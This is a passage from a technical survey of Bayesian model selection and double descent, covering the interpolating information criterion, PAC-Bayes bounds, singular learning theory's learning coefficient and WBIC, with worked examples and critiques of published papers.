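$$\frac1\beta\Big[D(P_{W,S}\,\|\,P_W P_S)+D(P_W P_S\,\|\,P_{W,S})\Big],$$

where W is the drawn parameter vector and S the training set. The bracket measures how strongly the parameters depend on the particular training set. When d is fixed and n grows, the new penalties reduce to the classical ones, d/n for AIC and (d/2n) log n for BIC.

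The test case was the random-feature model for which the classical BIC had selected a moderate size. The inputs had dimension 400 and the true function was linear. The posterior is Gaussian for this model, and Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the divergence that holds when n and d grow in proportion. The new AIC showed double descent, but the new BIC did not and favoured the largest models.

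The result for AIC is less informative than it sounds, because the new AIC equals the expected test loss by construction and so must show double descent whenever the test loss does. Its penalty depends on the unknown distribution of training sets, so Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the penalty from validation data.

The BIC divergence has one term proportional to the squared norm of the weights and another for the shape of the posterior. At a fixed prior, the norm term rose to a peak and then fell as the number of features grew, so the divergence followed a trend similar to the gap between test and training loss. The similarity did not hold across priors. A tighter prior multiplies the squared norm by a larger factor, so the divergence can grow even as the weights shrink.

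Chen and colleagues assumed a noise variance of 0.0025 to keep sampling stable, although the true variance was 0.1. In the theorem of Hodgkinson and colleagues, large models score well because the assumed noise variance is too low, so this choice may partly explain why the new BIC gives them better scores.

### Simple models and a second descent

Polson and Sokolov argue more broadly that Occam's razor and double descent are compatible, because the evidence favors simple models but large models can still predict well thanks to their priors. They illustrate the razor with the numbers −1, 3, 7, 11. If an arithmetic progression can have any integer from −50 to 50 as its start and as its step, there are 10,201 equally likely progressions. Only one matches the numbers, so the evidence is 1/10,201. A cubic can also match them, but its prior is spread over far more sequences, so its evidence is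 lower.

The falling prior in the table supports the part about priors, since it lets an infinite model predict better than any small least-squares fit. Polson and Sokolov cite earlier work on polynomials in which the prior variance also shrinks as the degree rises, and they warn that the wrong rate of shrinkage worsens predictions.

But they also write that the evidence "will always favor lower-dimensional models over higher-dimensional ones", which is wrong. Under the falling prior, the evidence is highest for the largest model, as in Hodgkinson and colleagues' theorem. The evidence is lower when the prior spreads its probability over many datasets unlike the observed one, and a model with more parameters doesn't necessarily have such a prior.

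Their two polynomial examples do not test the claim either. The test error curve comes from minimum-norm fits, while the evidence curve comes from a separate calculation with 20 points and peaks at an intermediate degree. The evidence formula uses the residuals from a least-squares fit, so it only works when there are fewer coefficients than points. They never calculate the evidence in the region where the second descent occurs.

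The minimum-norm fit is also an odd choice for a Bayesian when the data are noisy, as they were here. It is the limit of the posterior mean as the assumed noise goes to zero, under a prior that treats all coefficients equally.

Their formal definition creates a further difficulty. They write that Bayesian double descent occurs when the Bayes risk of a model falls again for sizes above n. The Bayes risk is the expected squared error of the posterior mean when the true parameters come from that model's own prior. Suppose that a larger model adds coefficients with independent priors and leaves the existing priors unchanged. If the modeller knew the true values of the added coefficients, they could subtract their effect and be left with the smaller model's problem. Extra information cannot raise the Bayes risk, so the larger model's risk without that information must be at least as high as the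 smaller model's. The risk therefore cannot fall as the model grows under such priors. A second descent in this sense requires priors that change with model size, for example by shrinking the old coefficients whenever new ones enter.

So a preference for simple functions is compatible with very large models that predict well. But Polson and Sokolov do not show that the usual double descent curve follows from Bayesian reasoning. In the regression examples, a well-chosen prior removes the peak.

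### Where evidence and test error disagree

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that the marginal likelihood is a poor guide to test error even when computed exactly. It averages the likelihood over the prior, whereas test error depends on the posterior.

Like any code length, the evidence includes the losses on the first few examples, and a vague prior makes these large. In the regression with five features, raising every prior variance from 1 to 100 divides the evidence by about 100,000 but hardly changes the posterior mean, because 40 examples determine five coefficients well. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the evidence can be much higher for one of two models even if their predictions are identical.

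Tuning a prior to maximize the evidence can also cause overfitting or underfitting. Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network as the mean of a Gaussian process prior and trained the network to maximize the evidence. The prior overfitted the training data, and the model made confident, bad predictions elsewhere. Underfitting can occur if the best parameters are large but small ones fit moderately well. A prior wide enough to include the best parameters also includes many bad ones, so maximizing the evidence may select a prior that is too narrow. This bias disappears with enough data.

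They also found that the evidence can be negatively correlated with test performance across neural network architectures. This is weaker support for their argument, because for networks they relied on the Laplace approximation, whose flaws they acknowledge, so the failure may lie there instead. (Other approximations exist for models that fit the data exactly and for models with flat directions in large samples.)

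Lotfi and colleagues do not reject the evidence altogether. They consider it the right tool for comparing fixed hypotheses, such as rival explanations of Mercury's orbit, and it often works well for tuning Gaussian processes. As a partial remedy for model selection, they propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the losses on the first examples and keeps

$$\sum_{i=m}^{n}\log p(D_i\mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1}).$$

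*A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, a review on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, questions how applicable and effective this remedy is in deep learning. Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, adds that Occam's razor and Bayesian model selection are both ambiguous about which objective to use with several data points. For example, the sum is the full log evidence when m = 1 and the negative of the loss on a single held-out example when m = n. Increasing m brings the measure closer to test error but leaves fewer examples to estimate it.

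The evidence is closely related to cross-validation, which is an argument in its favor, but this relation does not make it an estimate of test error at the full sample size. Hodgkinson and colleagues cite a result of Fong and Holmes that the log evidence is a sum of cross-validation scores in which the number of held-out examples runs from 1 to n. Most of these scores come from models trained on far fewer than n examples.

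Test error and the evidence can disagree during double descent. Under the equal prior in the 40-example regression, the posterior mean is close to the minimum-norm solution. Its test error falls from about 0.9 at 40 features to 0.46 at 55, a second descent, while the model's evidence score worsens from 240 to 269. In Hodgkinson and colleagues' pure-noise setting, the evidence improves at every size, including sizes where test error is rising. A theory that explains the second descent in test error therefore doesn't by itself explain rising evidence, or vice versa.

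## The interpolating information criterion

The exact evidence has a simple formula only because the regression model is linear and the prior and noise are Gaussian. Neural networks require an approximation, and the one behind BIC fails once d exceeds n. Hodgkinson and colleagues proposed a replacement for models that fit their training data exactly, the interpolating information criterion (IIC). Like BIC, it approximates minus twice the log evidence, and lower values are better. But it depends on the prior and doesn't add a fixed amount for each parameter.

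### From d parameters to n predictions

Let F(θ) be the list of n predictions that a model with parameters θ makes at the training inputs. The likelihood depends on θ only through these n numbers, so one can average it over predictions instead of parameters. Hodgkinson and colleagues call this Bayesian duality:

$$\int_{\mathbb{R}^d} p(y\mid F(\theta))\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta=\int_{\mathbb{R}^n}p(y\mid z)\,\pi^*(z)\,dz,\qquad \pi^*(z)=\int_{F(\theta)=z}\frac{\pi(\theta)}{\sqrt{\det J(\theta)}}\,d\theta.$$

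Here π* is the prior that the model implies for its predictions. Its density at z is an integral over all parameter settings that predict z, which form a surface of d − n dimensions. The n-by-n matrix J is DF·DFᵀ, where DF holds the derivatives of the n predictions with respect to the d parameters. Dividing by √det J is the usual correction for a change of variables. If z = 3θ, for example, the same probability covers a range three times as wide, so the density is a third as high.

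Suppose there is a single training example with outcome 2 and two features equal to 1, and both coefficients have a standard normal prior. The prediction is the sum of the coefficients, so its prior is normal with variance 2. The evidence can therefore be computed by integrating over the prediction instead of the two coefficients. Without noise, it is the density of that normal distribution at 2, about 0.10.

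The Laplace approximation works again in this form. As a function of the coefficients, the likelihood is flat along the line of pairs that add up to 2, but as a function of the predictions, it has one peak, at z = y, and decreases in every direction away from it. As the assumed noise goes to zero, the peak narrows around y and the evidence approaches π*(y).

For a nonlinear model, π*(y) is still an integral over a curved surface of exact fits. Hodgkinson and colleagues write the prior as proportional to exp(−R(θ)/τ), where R is a penalty such as half the sum of squares, and apply a second Laplace approximation as τ goes to zero. The integral then concentrates around θ*, which in this section means the exact fit with the smallest penalty, not the true coefficients. The order of the limits matters because if the noise and τ shrink at the same rate, the evidence concentrates around a compromise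 between fit and penalty instead.

### The general formula

Hodgkinson and colleagues then choose the τ that maximizes the approximate evidence, multiply minus its logarithm by 2/n and drop the constants. With θ₀ for the peak of the prior, the result is

$$\mathrm{IIC}=\log\big[R(\theta^*)-R(\theta_0)\big]+\frac1n\log\det J(\theta^*)+\frac1n\log\frac{\det\nabla^2_{\mathcal M}R(\theta^*)}{\det\nabla^2R(\theta_0)}-\log n.$$

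If a model has m outputs per example, nm replaces n. The toy network that multiplies its input by a and then by b shows what the terms measure. Suppose its only training example has input 1 and outcome 6, and R = (a² + b²)/2.

The term with R measures how far the parameters must be from the prior's peak to fit the data exactly. The exact fits lie on the hyperbola ab = 6, and the closest to the origin is a = b = √6, where R is 6. This term replaces the likelihood term in BIC, since every exact fit has the same likelihood.

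The term with J measures sharpness, which is how much the predictions change when the parameters change slightly. In the toy network, J is a² + b², so it is 12 at the closest fit and 37 at (1, 6), although both give the same function. For a neural network, J is the matrix of the empirical neural tangent kernel. Its nonzero eigenvalues match those of the second-derivative matrix of the training loss up to a constant factor. The second-derivative matrix is singular when d exceeds n, but J usually is not.

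The remaining determinants compare the penalty's curvature along the surface of exact fits, written ∇²_M, with its curvature at the prior's peak. The hyperbola bends away from the origin, so the penalty rises twice as fast along it as along a straight line, and the ratio is 2.

The toy network also violates the theorem's assumption that there is a single closest fit, because a = b = −√6 is equally close. Having two such fits only doubles the evidence. But 100 hidden units in a layer can be reordered in 100! ways without changing the function, so the number of equivalent fits grows with width. The term omitted by ignoring them is small only if there are many more examples than hidden units.

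### The formula for linear regression

In linear regression with R = ‖θ‖²/2, θ* is the minimum-norm solution, J is XXᵀ and the curvature ratio is 1. Hence

$$\mathrm{IIC}=2\log\|\theta^*\|+\frac1n\log\det(XX^\top)-\log n.$$

This formula is exact. The prior on the predictions is Gaussian with covariance τXXᵀ, so minus twice its log density at y is

$$n\log(2\pi\tau)+\log\det(XX^\top)+\frac{\|\theta^*\|^2}{\tau}.$$

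It is smallest at τ = ‖θ*‖²/n, and substituting this value gives n times the IIC plus a constant. The regression version is therefore the evidence with the assumed noise set to zero and the prior scale tuned to the data. It does not depend on the features' units, because multiplying every feature by 10 lowers the norm term by log 100 and raises the determinant term by the same amount.

The next table applies the criterion to the regression with 40 examples, with the strongest features first. The calculation uses the expected squared norm inside the logarithm.

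| Features d | 2 log‖θ*‖ | (1/n) log det(XXᵀ) − log n | IIC | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.34 | −0.63 | −0.29 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.37 | 0.48 |
| 55 | −0.15 | −0.21 | −0.36 | 0.47 |
| 100 | −0.85 | 0.68 | −0.17 | 0.67 |
| 200 | −1.56 | 1.50 | −0.06 | 0.85 |

The IIC is lowest near 50 features, where the test error is almost as low as that of the best exact fit. If Belkin and colleagues' 100 features enter in random order, the IIC falls from 0.38 at 55 features to −0.17 at 100, while the test error falls from 2.04 to 0.67. Unlike BIC, the IIC ranks these two sizes correctly in both orders, because the norm of the solution depends on how much of the signal the features carry.

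The IIC also identifies benign overfitting. In the earlier case of 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, if the strong directions carry a signal of variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.1, the IIC is about −1.9 and the test error is about 0.10. If all the directions are equally strong and the same 10 carry the signal, the IIC is about 0.1 and the test error is about 1.1.

### Why the criterion falls as features are added

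Suppose the labels are unrelated to the features. The squared norm of the minimum-norm solution is yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, and y has no preferred direction among the eigenvectors of XXᵀ. The squared norm is therefore about ‖y‖² times the average of 1/λ over the eigenvalues λ, or ‖y‖² divided by their harmonic mean. The determinant term, (1/n) log det(XXᵀ), is the logarithm of their geometric mean. So

$$\mathrm{IIC}\approx\log\|y\|^2-\log n+\log\frac{\text{geometric mean}}{\text{harmonic mean}}.$$

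The geometric mean is never below the harmonic mean, and the two are equal only if all the eigenvalues are equal. Eigenvalues of 1 and 9 have a geometric mean of 3 and a harmonic mean of 1.8, but for 9 and 11 the means are 9.95 and 9.90. Adding independent features makes the training inputs nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. The eigenvalues therefore become more alike, and the ratio of the geometric mean to the harmonic mean shrinks towards 1.

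For independent Gaussian features one can work out how fast. The determinant of XXᵀ is roughly the product d(d − 1)⋯(d − n + 1), and the harmonic mean is roughly d − n. When n is large, the logarithm of the ratio is then

$$\frac dn\log\frac{d}{d-n}-1,$$

which is 1.64 at d = 1.1n, 0.39 at d = 2n and 0.05 at d = 10n.

So the IIC falls with every added feature even when there is nothing to learn. This ranks the models correctly, since the test error of the minimum-norm solution also falls, from its peak towards the error of always predicting zero. But a falling IIC is not evidence that the features help to predict the outcome. A better sign is an IIC well below log(‖y‖²/n), its limit for very large d. In the table that limit is about 0.04.

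The fall depends on retuning the prior scale at every size. With every prior variance fixed at 1, minus twice the log evidence per example (omitting the constant log 2π) rises from 3.50 at 55 features to 5.19 at 200. Hodgkinson and colleagues' theorem that the evidence steadily improves in Gaussian processes also requires this retuning.

Hodgkinson and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect such a fall. If every coefficient has prior variance 1/d, the implied prior on the predictions is proportional to exp(−d‖X⁺z‖²/2), where X⁺z is the minimum-norm solution for outcomes z. Here d multiplies the exponent, as n does in a likelihood, so they suggest that suitable priors could make the evidence rise with d for any class of overparameterized models. Linear regression doesn't support this argument. For independent features, ‖X⁺z‖² shrinks like ‖z‖²/d, so the prior on the predictions approaches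 a fixed bell curve instead of sharpening as d grows.

### Joining BIC and the new criterion

Hodgkinson and colleagues proposed testing any criterion of this kind by whether it reproduces the known behaviour of overparameterized linear models. They fitted random Fourier features to 100 subsamples of 1,000 MNIST images and averaged the results. They plotted BIC below the interpolation threshold and the IIC above it. Together, the two curves show double descent, but only "excluding the critical region" around the threshold.

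BIC per example and the IIC are on the same scale, since BIC with an estimated noise variance, divided by n, omits the same constant as the IIC. In the 40-example regression, the combination selects the better model for both feature orders. With the strongest features first, BIC per example has a local minimum of −1.7 at 10 features, well below the best IIC of −0.37, and the small model predicts better. With the features in random order, the model with all 100 features predicts better, and its IIC of −0.17 is below BIC's local minimum of 0.04, which occurs with no features.

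The approach fails in the excluded region. With an estimated noise variance, BIC falls sharply before d reaches the threshold, so the modeller has to cut the curve earlier, and neither formula gives the cutoff point. The IIC rises as d decreases towards n, because the smallest eigenvalues of XXᵀ approach zero. The joined curve can therefore reflect the fall in error after the peak but not the rise before it.

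The two formulas also differ in that BIC treats all misfit as noise and ignores the prior, while the IIC assumes no noise and depends heavily on the prior. This change of assumptions at the threshold may explain part of the joined curve's shape. When the noise variance and the type of prior are the same on both sides of the threshold, the exact evidence shows no double descent in either the 40-example regression or the random-feature model of Chen and colleagues.

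### Regularization and sharpness

Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, propose replacing bias and variance beyond the threshold with the two parts of the regression formula. As features are added, the regularization term, 2 log‖θ*‖, falls and the sharpness term, which contains the determinant, rises, as in the table above. However, the split between the two terms depends on the units of the features, so only their sum can be used to rank models.

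The interpolating information criterion (IIC) was tested on eight datasets, seven of images and one of facial and oral temperatures. Each test varied the number of random Fourier features beyond the interpolation threshold and measured the rank correlation between the IIC and test error. For minimum-norm solutions, the correlation was 0.80 ± 0.21 for the temperatures, 0.98 for one set of digits and 1.00 for the other six image datasets.

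These correlations are less impressive than they look, because where test error falls steadily with d, any score that also falls steadily has a rank correlation of 1 with it, even the negative of the number of features. The experiment with polynomial features on the temperature data is more informative, because the IIC rose and fell roughly with the test error, which a count of features cannot do. But this is a single dataset, and Hu and Hodgkinson show the agreement only as curves.

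They also extended the criterion to other penalties, using priors proportional to exp(−Σ|θ_j|ᵖ/τ). The Laplace approximation does not apply for p = 1, which favours solutions with many zero coefficients, and they needed a different derivation. In their experiments, both terms then fell as features were added, so the trade-off disappeared.

For p above 2, their formula requires d to be at most np/(p − 2), which is 120 features for p = 3 and 40 examples. Beyond that limit, the approximate evidence has no best prior scale. This problem comes from the approximation. The exact density of the outcomes goes to zero both when the prior is extremely narrow and when it is extremely wide, so a best scale always exists. Hu and Hodgkinson instead regard the problem as a failure of the marginal likelihood.

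The formula for p above 2 also appears to contain an error. The derivation requires the determinant of the penalty's curvature along the surface of exact fits, but it uses the product of the curvatures for all d coefficients. For two coefficients with a fixed sum, the correct value is the average of the two curvatures, not their product. As a result, doubling every outcome raises the criterion by p log 2, although the increase should be 2 log 2 for any density of n outcomes. The correlations reported for p = 3 depend on this formula.

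### PAC-Bayes bounds

A low IIC means high evidence, which is not the same as low test error. PAC-Bayes bounds offer a possible link. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They limit the test error of parameters drawn at random from a distribution ρ, which may depend on the data, in terms of its distance from a prior π fixed in advance. Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues (2023), in *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion*, use this version, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ over training sets:

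$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[\text{test loss}]\le\mathbb{E}_\rho[\text{training loss}]+\frac1n\Big[D(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\log\zeta+\log\frac1\delta\Big].$$

D is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and ζ measures how much the training loss varies between training sets for parameters drawn from the prior. The idea is that training can't have overfitted much if it moved the parameters only a little from what the prior favoured. If the prior is spread evenly over 1,024 settings and training picks one, D is log 1,024, or 6.9, which adds only 0.007 to the bound when n is 1,000. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. Wilson notes that such bounds can track double descent, because larger networks can be more compressible at a similar training loss.

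Now let the loss be minus the log-likelihood and let ρ be the Bayesian posterior. The average training loss plus D/n then equals minus the log evidence divided by n, by the identity that Chen and colleagues use. High evidence therefore guarantees a low average test loss if ζ is not too large. The bound only limits the test loss from above, so a model with low evidence may still predict well.

Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues extend this to exact fits by letting the assumed noise go to zero. For squared error and one output, they prove that twice the expected test error is at most the sum of 1 + log 2π + IIC, a term for the variation in the loss at the prior's peak, and terms that vanish as n grows.

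This cannot hold in general. Recording the outcomes in kilometres instead of metres divides the squared error by a million and lowers the IIC by 13.8, so the right-hand side can become negative, which is impossible for a squared error. The problem arises in the limit of zero noise variance, where the posterior is confined to exact fits. A continuous prior gives these fits a total probability of zero, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior is infinite. The link between evidence and test loss holds only when the noise variance is above zero, and the IIC doesn't cover that case.

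### Using the criterion on neural networks

The general formula covers smooth networks, but the experiments so far use linear models on fixed features. One obstacle is that nobody knows the form of the penalty R for a network trained without an explicit penalty, where R stands for whatever leads the optimizer and the starting weights to one exact fit rather than another. Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues leave this to future research.

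The usual loss for classifiers is another obstacle. It approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so there is no surface of exact fits. Hodgkinson and colleagues suggest using squared error on the class labels instead. The approximation is also less reliable for networks than for regression. It is accurate for small τ, but the criterion uses the τ that gives the highest evidence, and that τ may not be small.

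The sharpness term can now be estimated, though it takes a lot of computation. For 50,000 images in ten classes, J has 500,000 rows. *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that for a trained ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the determinant changes by a predictable factor with each added image, so one can extrapolate it from smaller samples. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) uses the theory to derive a family of probability densities for J in networks that fit their data exactly, but doesn't compute the criterion.

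A more direct way to choose among exact fits is to measure how much their predictions depend on the training sample. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) defines a classifier's expressed information at an input as the entropy of its prediction there when it is retrained on a newly drawn training sample. Every classifier that fits noisy labels exactly must store the same amount of label noise, but that noise need not affect predictions at new inputs. On an artificial task with 4,096 examples, five methods fitted the training labels almost perfectly. Their expressed information ranged from 0.007 to 0.660 bits, and their error above the best achievable rose in the same order, from 0.001 to 0.131.

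Expressed information peaks along with test error in double descent, whereas the IIC joined to BIC does not. To estimate it, one trains each candidate once on each half of the data and compares the two resulting models' predictions on unlabelled inputs. On 15 real datasets with label noise, choosing the candidate with the least expressed information gave 60% less regret (extra error compared with the best candidate) than using a held-out validation set. It matched five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the computation. Like the effective parameter count, expressed information does not capture errors that all training samples share. For example, it is zero for a classifier that always predicts the same class. Nikolaou accordingly finds that the rule fails when some candidates underfit or when one class is mislabelled more often than another.

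## The corrected penalty of singular learning theory

The interpolating information criterion is for models with too few examples to determine their parameters. Neural networks violate BIC's assumptions in a second way, which more data can't fix. Singular learning theory, which Watanabe has developed since the late 1990s, corrects BIC's penalty for this problem. In some networks, the corrected penalty stops growing as the network gets wider.

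### A surface of best fits

In linear regression with independent features, the flat directions of the likelihood disappear once n exceeds d, but in a neural network some of them remain. For example, if a hidden unit has an output weight of zero, its input weights can take any values without changing the function. The settings that reproduce the true function therefore form a curve or surface along which the expected loss is constant. BIC approximates the likelihood around its peak with a single bell curve, which does not fit this shape at any sample size.

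A model is singular if it fails either of Watanabe's two conditions for a regular model. Watanabe notes that models with layers or hidden variables, such as Gaussian mixtures and hidden Markov models, are generally singular.

### The learning coefficient

Let K(θ) be the expected loss at θ minus the minimum expected loss, where the loss is minus the log probability of a new example. After n examples, the parameters that remain plausible are roughly those with K(θ) below 1/n. The evidence is then about the likelihood of a best fit times the share of the prior on these parameters, so the penalty depends on how fast that share shrinks as n grows.

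Watanabe showed that the share of the prior with K(θ) below a small ε is proportional to

$$\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ (unrelated to the ridge penalty) is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. In a regular model, the region is an ellipsoid with a radius of order √ε in each of d directions, so λ is d/2 and m is 1. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the simplest singular case, K = a²b² with two parameters. The region is a thin cross around the two axes with an area of order √ε log(1/ε), so λ is ½, instead of the 1 of a regular model with two parameters, and m is 2.

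Setting ε to 1/n gives Watanabe's replacement for BIC. With L_n(θ₀) for the average training loss at a best parameter setting,

$$-\log Z = nL_n(\theta_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+\text{a bounded random term}.$$

The learning coefficient is never above d/2, and it is below d/2 whenever the best settings form a curve or surface.

The learning coefficient λ also determines the average test error of Bayesian prediction, which averages over the posterior instead of using one fit. The minus log evidence is a sum of successive prediction losses, so the expected loss on the next example exceeds the minimum by about λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, or about λ/n. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², this is an extra squared error of about 2σ²λ/n. In a regular model this equals the usual σ²d/n.

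The value of λ depends on the true function, which the modeller does not know. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) avoids the problem:

$$\mathrm{WBIC}=\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[nL_n(\theta)\big],\qquad \beta=\frac1{\log n}.$$

The average is over parameters drawn with probability proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to the power β. Because β is below 1, these draws spread further from the best fits than draws from the posterior do. Under this distribution, nK(θ) averages about λ/β, which equals the penalty, λ log n. Watanabe proved that WBIC has the same leading terms as minus the log evidence. In a regular model, WBIC agrees with half of BIC.

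### A linear network with H hidden units

Consider a network with one input, one output and H hidden units that do not transform their inputs. Its prediction is

$$(a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_Hb_H)\,x,$$

so it has d = 2H parameters. Suppose that the true function is zero and the outcomes are pure noise. Only the slope, the sum in brackets, affects the predictions, and K is proportional to its square. The plausible parameters are those whose slope is within about 1/√n of zero. They form a thin layer around a surface of 2H − 1 dimensions. The layer's share of the prior is proportional to its thickness, 1/√n, so λ is ½ for every H.

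For a network with H hidden units and n examples, a BIC-type penalty is H log n, while the correct one is ½ log n. With 10 hidden units and 1,000 examples, these are about 69 and 3.5. The extra squared error is about σ²/n at every width, the same as for a regression with one coefficient.

The penalty thus stops growing with width but does not fall. It rises slightly from one hidden unit to two. With one unit, K is proportional to a²b², so m is 2 and the penalty is lower by log log n, which is 1.9 at n = 1,000. With two or more units, m is 1 and this reduction disappears.

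### Wider and deeper networks

*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives a formula for λ in linear networks of any width and depth. The table uses this formula for networks with 10 inputs, 10 outputs, one hidden layer and no bias terms. The true function is again zero.

| Hidden units | Parameters d | BIC's d/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
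| 5 | 100 | 50 | 22 |
| 10 | 200 | 100 | 37.5 |
| 20 | 400 | 200 | 50 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50 |

The learning coefficient rises until the network has 19 hidden units and then stays at 50, which is half the number of entries in the 10-by-10 matrix that links inputs to outputs. A very wide network therefore has the same penalty as an ordinary regression that estimates that matrix directly.

Extra depth, by contrast, can lower λ. If every layer has 10 units and the true matrix is zero, going from one weight matrix to two, five and ten raises d from 100 to 200, 500 and 1,000, but λ falls from 50 to 37.5, 30 and 27.5. It falls because a product of more matrices is close to zero for a larger share of the prior. If the true matrix has full rank, λ is 50 at every depth. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas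 and Tsukahara (2026) also found that λ can fall as layers are added to networks that reuse two weights and raise their hidden values to a fixed power.

In nonlinear networks λ may keep growing with width. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derived bounds for networks with one hidden layer, which match earlier exact results when there is one input. Suppose a network has one input, one output and H tanh hidden units, and the true function is zero. The network's output is then a sum of terms in x, x³, x⁵, and so on. In Kurumadani's calculation, each term in effect uses up as many of the H input weights as its power, starting with x, and adds ½ to λ. Nine hidden units are enough for the first three terms, since 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, so λ is 1.5. In general λ is about √H/2. At 100 hidden units it is 5, compared with BIC's 100, but it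 grows without limit as hidden units are added.

*Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) proves an upper bound on the penalty for deep networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. If a smaller ReLU network generated the data and the inputs are bounded, the coefficient of log n is at most half the number of parameters in that smaller network, however large the fitted network is.

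The bound also contains a term that does not grow with n but can grow with the size of the fitted network. The proof counts only parameter settings in which many redundant weights have a prescribed sign. Under independent symmetric priors, each sign restriction halves the prior probability, which adds about 0.69 to the bound. BIC likewise leaves out terms that grow with d.

### More parameters than examples

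Aoyagi writes that known values of λ for deep networks explain double descent, which the paper describes as training and generalization error falling together. These values can explain why a larger network need not predict worse, but not the peak, because the peak moves to larger models as n grows and λ does not depend on n.

In the regression with 40 training examples, the model is regular when the features are independent, because enough data would determine every coefficient. Its learning coefficient is therefore d/2, and the corrected penalty is the same as BIC's. The flat directions that appear when d exceeds n come from a shortage of examples. Watanabe's theorem does not cover this case, because it lets n go to infinity while the model stays fixed.

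The same limit removes the peak from the predicted test error. For least squares below the threshold, noise raises the error by a factor that one can expand as

$$\frac{d}{n-d-1}=\frac dn+\frac{d(d+1)}{n^2}+\cdots$$

The learning coefficient gives only the first term. At 38 features that term is 0.95, while the exact value is 38.

WBIC can still be computed with more parameters than examples, but it no longer approximates the evidence. Under the equal prior, which gives every coefficient variance 1, WBIC doubled to match BIC's scale stays close to BIC over most of the range below the threshold. It then levels off, at about 147 for both 55 and 200 features, because only the directions that the data determine add log n to it. The exact evidence score keeps getting worse between these sizes. Unlike BIC, WBIC does not keep rising as features are added, but it has neither a peak nor a second descent.

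*Learning Capacity* (2023) measures a quantity related to λ at a given sample size instead of in the large-sample limit. With few examples, test loss rose with this capacity, as in the right half of the textbook U-shaped curve. With many examples, it levelled off. Test loss did not descend a second time in either case.

### Estimates for trained networks

The theory also concerns Bayesian averaging, but gradient descent produces a single setting of the weights. As n grows, the posterior concentrates near the best settings with the smallest λ, which leave the most room for the weights to vary. Levine calls it a central open question whether gradient descent tends to find the same solutions.

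To study single solutions, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined λ for the neighbourhood of one setting θ*. Their estimator is a local version of WBIC:

$$\hat\lambda(\theta^*)=\frac{n}{\log n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\beta[L_n(\theta)]-L_n(\theta^*)\Big).$$

The average is over random moves around θ*, with a penalty on squared distance from θ* to keep them nearby. A small estimate means that these moves barely raise the loss.

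In linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, the estimates were close to the theoretical values, even at solutions found by SGD. The largest networks had a hundred times as many parameters as their million examples, but they had at most 3,000 inputs, so the examples were more than enough to determine the linear function. The test therefore supports the estimator for singular models, but not near the double descent peak.

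Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, even though training loss reached zero in most runs. So the estimate can differ between networks that BIC scores alike. Nobody knows the true λ of these networks, so the estimates are meaningful only relative to one another. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues add that the sampling method is not guaranteed to converge.

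The training method also affects the estimated learning coefficient. *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024) compared SGD with natural gradient descent, which rescales each step by the curvature of the loss. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, natural gradient descent gave higher estimates over a range of network sizes. In some runs that switched from SGD to natural gradient descent, the estimate rose after the switch. A theory based only on the model, the prior and the true function cannot predict such differences.

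Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved results that do not require Bayesian averaging. One is that at any local minimum of the expected loss, at most 2λ directions have nonzero curvature. The effective dimensionality that Maddox and colleagues revived is therefore also at most 2λ when computed from the expected loss.

Another result bounds the test error of any trained network whose weights lie close enough to a setting that predicts as well as possible. Its main term is

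$$96\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda LB}{n}},$$

where B is the largest possible loss near that setting and L measures how fast the loss changes with the weights. If both are 1, λ is 50 and n is 10,000, this term is 9.6, far above the largest possible loss. The bound also shrinks like 1/√n, more slowly than the Bayesian λ/n.

The condition on the weights is a more serious limit for double descent. Test error is near its minimum when the weights are close to a setting that predicts as well as possible. A network at the peak has fitted noise and predicts badly, so its weights are not close to any such setting.

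## Code lengths of trained networks

A code length is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the training labels to someone who has only the inputs. It therefore has an absolute scale, unlike the estimated learning coefficient of a trained network. The sender can use networks to shorten the message without transmitting or counting their weights.

### Sending labels instead of weights

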